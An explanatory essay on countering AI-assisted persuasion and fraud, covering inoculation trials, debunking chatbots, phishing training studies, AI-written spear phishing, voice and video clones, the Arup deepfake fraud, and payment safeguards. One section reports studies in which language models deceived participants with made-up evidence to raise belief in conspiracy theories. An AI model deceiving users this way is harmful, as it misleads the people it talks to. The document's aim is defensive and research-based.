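Google has run similar video campaigns in Central and Eastern Europe and in Germany, where the videos had over 42 million views. Wang and colleagues point out that the test of the German campaign also asked viewers directly about the manipulation technique. The campaign's success on that test is therefore weak evidence of what viewers later believed or shared.

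Schools can repeat a lesson over many years, which an advertisement can't. Finland teaches media literacy throughout schooling, and Taiwan combines school lessons with volunteer fact-checking. People often cite both as models, but comparing countries provides only correlational evidence. Finland also has well-trained teachers, high trust in public institutions and a language that few foreign propagandists write well, and any of these could explain why false stories do less damage there. A government could measure the effect of the lessons by introducing them first in randomly chosen schools and, a year later, testing pupils there and in other schools on the same mixture of true and false posts.

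### Preparing people for persuasive chatbots

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning alone, without the weakened example that inoculation also includes. It worked about equally well across housing policy and 15 other political questions, with one model from OpenAI and another from xAI. But participants talked to the chatbot straight after reading the warning, so the trials can't show whether anyone would remember it a week later.

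Adding a weakened example might make the lesson last, but no published trial seems to have tested the full combination before a political conversation with a chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it unclear whether prebunking carries over from posts and videos to conversations, where helpful and manipulative replies alternate and the user has to respond to each as it arrives. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) explores a more active approach, in which people learn about persuasion by playing the part of a model in training.

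The existing videos probably teach the wrong signs for this purpose. The most persuasive political chatbots mostly recite facts, and a person trained to look for outrage or scapegoats could easily miss a calm, one-sided list of them. A better weakened example would be a short conversation about something trivial, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, in which the chatbot makes only true claims but leaves out everything on the other side. The lesson could then show what the chatbot left out.

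### AI conversations that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also help people who already believe something false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group talked to the model about something else. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect remained two months later, even though many psychologists had thought evidence couldn't change such beliefs because they met deep needs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

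The journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a programming error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. This is more reassuring than the corrected data because it doesn't depend on the original data.

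Later trials extend the finding to other beliefs and help explain it. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the approach on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A tailored conversation reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply telling them the claims were wrong. Appealing to their values worked no better than giving them information. *Just the facts* reports that the effect survived most of the changes the researchers made across eight versions of the conversation. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter emerging theories before people become attached to them.

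The AI's reputation for neutrality doesn't seem essential. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI, not because of it. A patient, well-informed person could presumably do the same, but few people can answer detailed claims about any conspiracy theory at any hour.

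### Why the same ability serves manipulators

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies with 3,996 people, in which models could both increase and decrease belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. Participants whom a model had deceived then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims.

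Both tasks require the model to find out why each person believes something and to reply with relevant detail. People can't check most of that detail during the conversation, so an invented document may impress them as much as a real one. Instructing the model to stick to accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy theories, presumably because little true evidence supports them. A company can build that instruction into its own chatbot, but a manipulator who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

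Defenders also have more trouble finding an audience than manipulators, who can hide the purpose of a conversation. Researchers pay believers to talk to a debunking chatbot, and few people would look for one without being paid. The general-purpose chatbots that people already use are therefore probably the most practical place for corrections. If someone asks one whether the moon landings were faked, a detailed, accurate answer could have much of the effect that the debunking chatbot had in the trials. Teaching people to distrust every chatbot would reduce that benefit, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that suspicion of bias weakens accurate corrections too.

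## Phishing, cloned voices and payment checks

Criminals often impersonate somebody the victim trusts, such as a bank, a colleague or a boss. AI helps them by writing personal messages cheaply and copying faces and voices. Most companies respond by training staff to spot fakes. They can also change how staff log in and approve payments, so that a fake does less damage even when somebody believes it.

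### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

In the usual kind of phishing training, an employer sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing message, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. More than 19,500 employees received one imitation message a month for eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of advice after clicking, while a fifth saw only an error page. The click rates below are simple averages over the ten messages used.

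| What people saw after clicking | Average click rate | Advice sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Error page only | 13.8% | None offered |
| Fixed page with general advice | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Fixed page about the message they had clicked on | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Interactive exercise with general advice | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Interactive exercise about the message they had clicked on | 12.1% | 23.5% |

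Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The reduction is statistically significant but offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one click. If an attacker writes to 20 people who each decide independently, the chance of at least one click is about 95% without training and 92% with it. The wording of the message mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

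No kind of training was clearly better than the others for the people assigned to it. Among those assigned interactive exercises, people who had completed one had 19% lower odds of later clicking than people who had not. Completing a fixed page brought no such advantage, and Ho and colleagues take this difference as some evidence that the exercises taught people something. But completing an exercise required answering every question, so those who finished may already have been more careful.

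Over half of the advice sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. The method also misses anyone who hasn't clicked yet. About 10% of staff clicked in a typical month, but 56% clicked at least once over eight months. Compulsory training doesn't seem to solve the problem, because staff who had just taken the organisation's annual course clicked about as often as those overdue for it.

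### Trials with larger effects

The best evidence for training comes from an experiment at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019), Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned 10,929 employees, by organisational unit, to four groups. The first group received three emails about phishing, the second received an imitation phishing message and a short explanation later that day, the third received both, and the fourth received nothing. Everyone then got a new imitation message that asked for their password. In the untrained group, 22% entered a password, compared with 16% after the information emails, 14% after the practice message and 13% after both.

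An eight-point drop in passwords given away is a much better result than the one in San Diego, possibly because whole groups got the lesson, including people who would not have clicked. But the final test came only 40 days after the practice message and looked much like it. Baillon and colleagues also did not record what people typed, so some of the passwords may have been false.

Training all staff may not be enough to protect a company from phishing. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology company. They gave staff lectures, or lectures plus exercises, then sent each person one imitation phishing message within three months. Training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting, though the untrained group was small. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed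 more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that giving people advice after they clicked did not help and may have made them more susceptible.

Phishing training and practice messages may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues describe a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which trained people did no better than people who had only been warned about the consequences of failing another test. The Dutch practice message fits this explanation, because its follow-up did not teach people how to recognise phishing.

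Reports of much larger benefits often lack an untrained comparison group. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report that compulsory training halved failures within six months among about 1,300 employees. But the share of employees who fell for a message ranged from 0% to 36% depending on the message, so messages that were easier to spot later in the year could have produced much of the drop.

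Like the videos about manipulation, cybersecurity training improves what people know more reliably than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies and found a large effect on knowledge and attitudes (*d* = 1.02). The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80.

Staff may be more useful for raising the alarm, since one person's report can protect everyone else. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 imitation phishing campaigns at a university, staff reported only 5.6% of the messages. But if 100 people receive the same message and each has an independent 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.7%. The study also found that people who clicked once were more likely to click next time, and that advice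 pages encouraging them to report largely removed this tendency. The security team still has to act quickly, because in Rozema and Davis' trial somebody reported the message before anyone clicked in only 36% to 55% of campaigns.

### Phishing written by AI

Reporting a phishing message protects fewer colleagues if everybody receives a different one. Until recently, personalised messages like those sent to the arms manufacturer's staff in the earlier example each took time to write, so only a patient criminal could produce them.

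*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an early test, first released in 2024, in which 101 participants in four groups were sent messages containing links. Of those sent messages that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked, the same share as for messages by human experts. Only 12% clicked on the comparison messages. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 20 points either way, so the test showed that personalised AI messages could work, but not that they were as good as an expert's.

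*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer figures from an experiment with about 7,700 people at a university.

| Imitation message | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| The same message for everyone, written by AI or people | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 24.2% |

People were still better than AI at getting recipients to click on phishing messages, though only about 100 recipients got the human-written messages. The difference in cost is much larger. Each AI message cost about three cents, or 30 cents per click, while the human writers spent nearly 12 hours on 100 messages, or about half an hour per click. A criminal can now afford to send a personal message to every employee instead of just the finance chief.

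The 10% is probably a low estimate, because Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on their own equipment. The university's commercial filters flagged only one of 3,949 messages, though a security team that had received a report could still have blocked the rest by searching for sender names the messages shared. AI personalisation raised the click rate by about six percentage points, while the training in San Diego lowered it by less than two. The two figures come from different organisations, but they suggest that AI personalisation could easily outweigh the benefit of training.

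### Recognising cloned voices and faces

A phone call used to be a good way to check a suspicious email. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial service. Listeners who did not know that some of the voices were artificial heard a real clip and a clone of the same person, and about 80% of the time they thought both were the same speaker.

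Another 300 listeners knew they had to tell real voices from artificial ones. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. They mistook about a third of the real voices for clones. If one call in 1,000 were fake and people judged only by the sound, about one in 540 of the calls they judged fake would actually be fake. In practice people also notice what the caller wants, and an unusual request for money is a much better warning sign than how the voice sounds.

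Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people identified voices correctly 70% to 80% of the time. Those studies used less advanced clones, so the lower scores in Barrington's study may reflect better technology, although the clips and tasks also differed. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners tended to label clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make the listeners better at picking them out.

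The results for faces and video are similar. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers and found that people were right about 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Training can help a little. Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of training on flaws such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth. Without the training, people with ordinary face-recognition skills tended to take fake faces for real ones and identified only 31% of the fakes. With it, they identified 51%, which is still about the same as guessing.

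Those faces came from an image generator released in 2021, and newer generators make fewer such mistakes. The same thing happened with blinking. In 2018 researchers noticed that people in fake videos rarely blinked, because the photographs used to train the software seldom showed closed eyes. Developers could fix this by adding pictures of closed eyes. Developers can try to remove any flaw that a teacher can describe to a class. An outdated lesson can do harm, since somebody who has learned to look for bad teeth may trust a fake with perfect ones.

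### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction". It appeared to come from the firm's finance chief in Britain, according to CFO Dive. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Police said the criminals had faked everyone else on the call using public video and audio, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

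The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Business Insider reports that the fraud was discovered about a week later, when the employee contacted headquarters. A police superintendent quoted by Tech Monitor thought the criminals had prepared the video in advance and added fake voices. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud. But that test is also becoming less reliable, because software can now change a person's face and voice during a live call.

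Arup has published few details of its internal checks, so the table assumes that none of these four measures was in use.

| Measure | When it would have intervened | Likely effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call back on a number from the firm's own directory | Before the first transfer | The real finance chief says there is no such transaction | The employee may skip the call because the request is secret |
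| Approval by somebody who was not on the video call | Before each transfer | The second person asks for evidence or makes the call back | The criminals may deceive both people, or the second may approve without checking |
| Delay on large payments to new accounts | Between the order and the payment | Time to discover the fraud, if the delay is long enough | Nobody may use the time to check |
| Phishing-resistant login | When somebody logs in | Almost none | The employee already had permission to make payments |

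The call back is the best of these because it would have worked however convincing the video was. The employee must look up the number independently, since a number in the suspicious message would lead back to the criminals. The firm also needs to apply the rule to its most senior people, because an employee who expects the finance chief to react angrily has a strong reason not to call.

A second approver would have had 15 chances to stop the fraud. If the approver had an independent 30% chance of noticing a problem each time, all 15 transfers would have gone through only about 0.5% of the time. But the chances would not be independent, because once somebody has approved the first payment, the next one looks routine. The firm should therefore concentrate its checks on the first payment to a new account.

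A 24-hour delay would probably have expired before the employee contacted headquarters. A week's delay might have saved at least some of the money, but few businesses could hold all their payments that long. A shorter delay would work if the firm used it to make the call back.

Arup said in a statement that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, so the login would have made no difference (Webjosh, *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*).

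### What the checks cost

Callbacks take staff time and can delay honest payments. If a firm makes 200 payments a week to new or changed accounts and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take about 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. If the firm set a threshold that only the ten largest payments exceeded, the calls would take an hour and 40 minutes. Criminals could then split a large sum into smaller payments to stay below the threshold, so the firm should apply it to the total going to each new recipient. Arup's transfers averaged $1.7 million, so almost any sensible threshold would have prompted a call.

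If each call costs $10 in staff time, the money Arup lost would have paid for more than two and a half million calls. Delay may be a bigger problem than the expense, because an urgent payment can arrive late when nobody answers the phone. Firms can reduce such delays by agreeing a second contact with each supplier in advance.

The same rule works at home and costs nothing. Someone who gets a call that seems to be from a grandchild in trouble can hang up and call the grandchild on the number they already have. Families can also agree on a secret phrase, though people may forget it under stress.

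### Logins that work only on the real site

Phishing-resistant logins protect against a different attack, in which a criminal copies a login page and collects the passwords people type there. A code sent by text message offers only partial protection, because the victim can type the code into the fake page too.

A hardware security key is a small device that holds a secret number. When the user logs in, the real site sends a fresh challenge and the key signs it with the secret. The browser adds the address of the site the user is on to what the key signs. A fake page has a different address, so the real site would reject the signature even if the user noticed nothing wrong with the page. Passkeys work the same way but store the secret on a phone or computer.

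In 2019 Google reported that text-message codes had blocked 76% of targeted attacks in a study of its accounts, and that security keys had blocked all of them. Rozema and Davis cite estimates that a group running phishing attacks in 2022 compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. Cloudflare, also a target, reported that three of its employees had typed their passwords into a fake page, but the attackers could not log in because they did not have the employees' security keys.

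Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to invest in such measures than in training. They also recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct site. At an assumed $30 each, two security keys for every employee in their trial would cost about $1.2 million, and the organisation would also have to replace lost keys and update old systems. Passkeys avoid most of the expense for staff who already have a suitable phone.

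Attackers can still bypass the key. A criminal using a cloned voice could ring the IT help desk, claim to have lost a phone and ask for a new login. The help desk therefore needs a call-back rule of its own.

### Payment holds and refunds

This kind of fraud was already common before convincing fakes became easy to make. Victims reported $2.77 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or stolen email accounts to redirect payments. UK Finance, an industry association, reported that criminals tricked British bank customers into sending them about £450 million that year, in about 186,000 cases. These totals don't show how much of the fraud involved AI, and they leave out unreported cases.

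Banks can intervene when a customer has not checked a payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The problem is again the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software holds 70% of the fraudulent ones and 0.5% of the honest ones. The bank would then hold 70 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones.

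The average British case in 2024 involved about £2,400. If holding a fraudulent payment always saved the money, the bank would prevent £168,000 of losses a day, or about £34 for each honest payment it delayed. A day's delay costs most people less than that, but a late deposit on a house could cost thousands. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because criminals coach victims on what to tell the bank. A bank could reduce the harm from delays by releasing a payment once the customer has confirmed it with the recipient on a known phone number.

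Britain also requires banks to refund most victims. Under a rule that took effect on 7 October 2024, a victim can recover up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to find and close accounts that criminals use. The regulator reported that in the rule's first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases it covered.

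Refunds compensate victims but leave the criminals with the money, and banks may pass the cost on to all their customers. Some people may also take less care if they expect a refund. The rule partly addresses this by letting banks deduct up to £100 and refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. The number of cases fell by about a fifth in 2024, but the rule was not in force for most of that year, so it is hard to tell whether it has reduced fraud.

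The rule covers only payments within the UK by individuals, charities and very small businesses. A firm of Arup's size could not have claimed even if the fraud had happened in London, and the average transfer in that fraud was more than 15 times the limit. For large companies, calling back before the first payment is still the cheapest protection.
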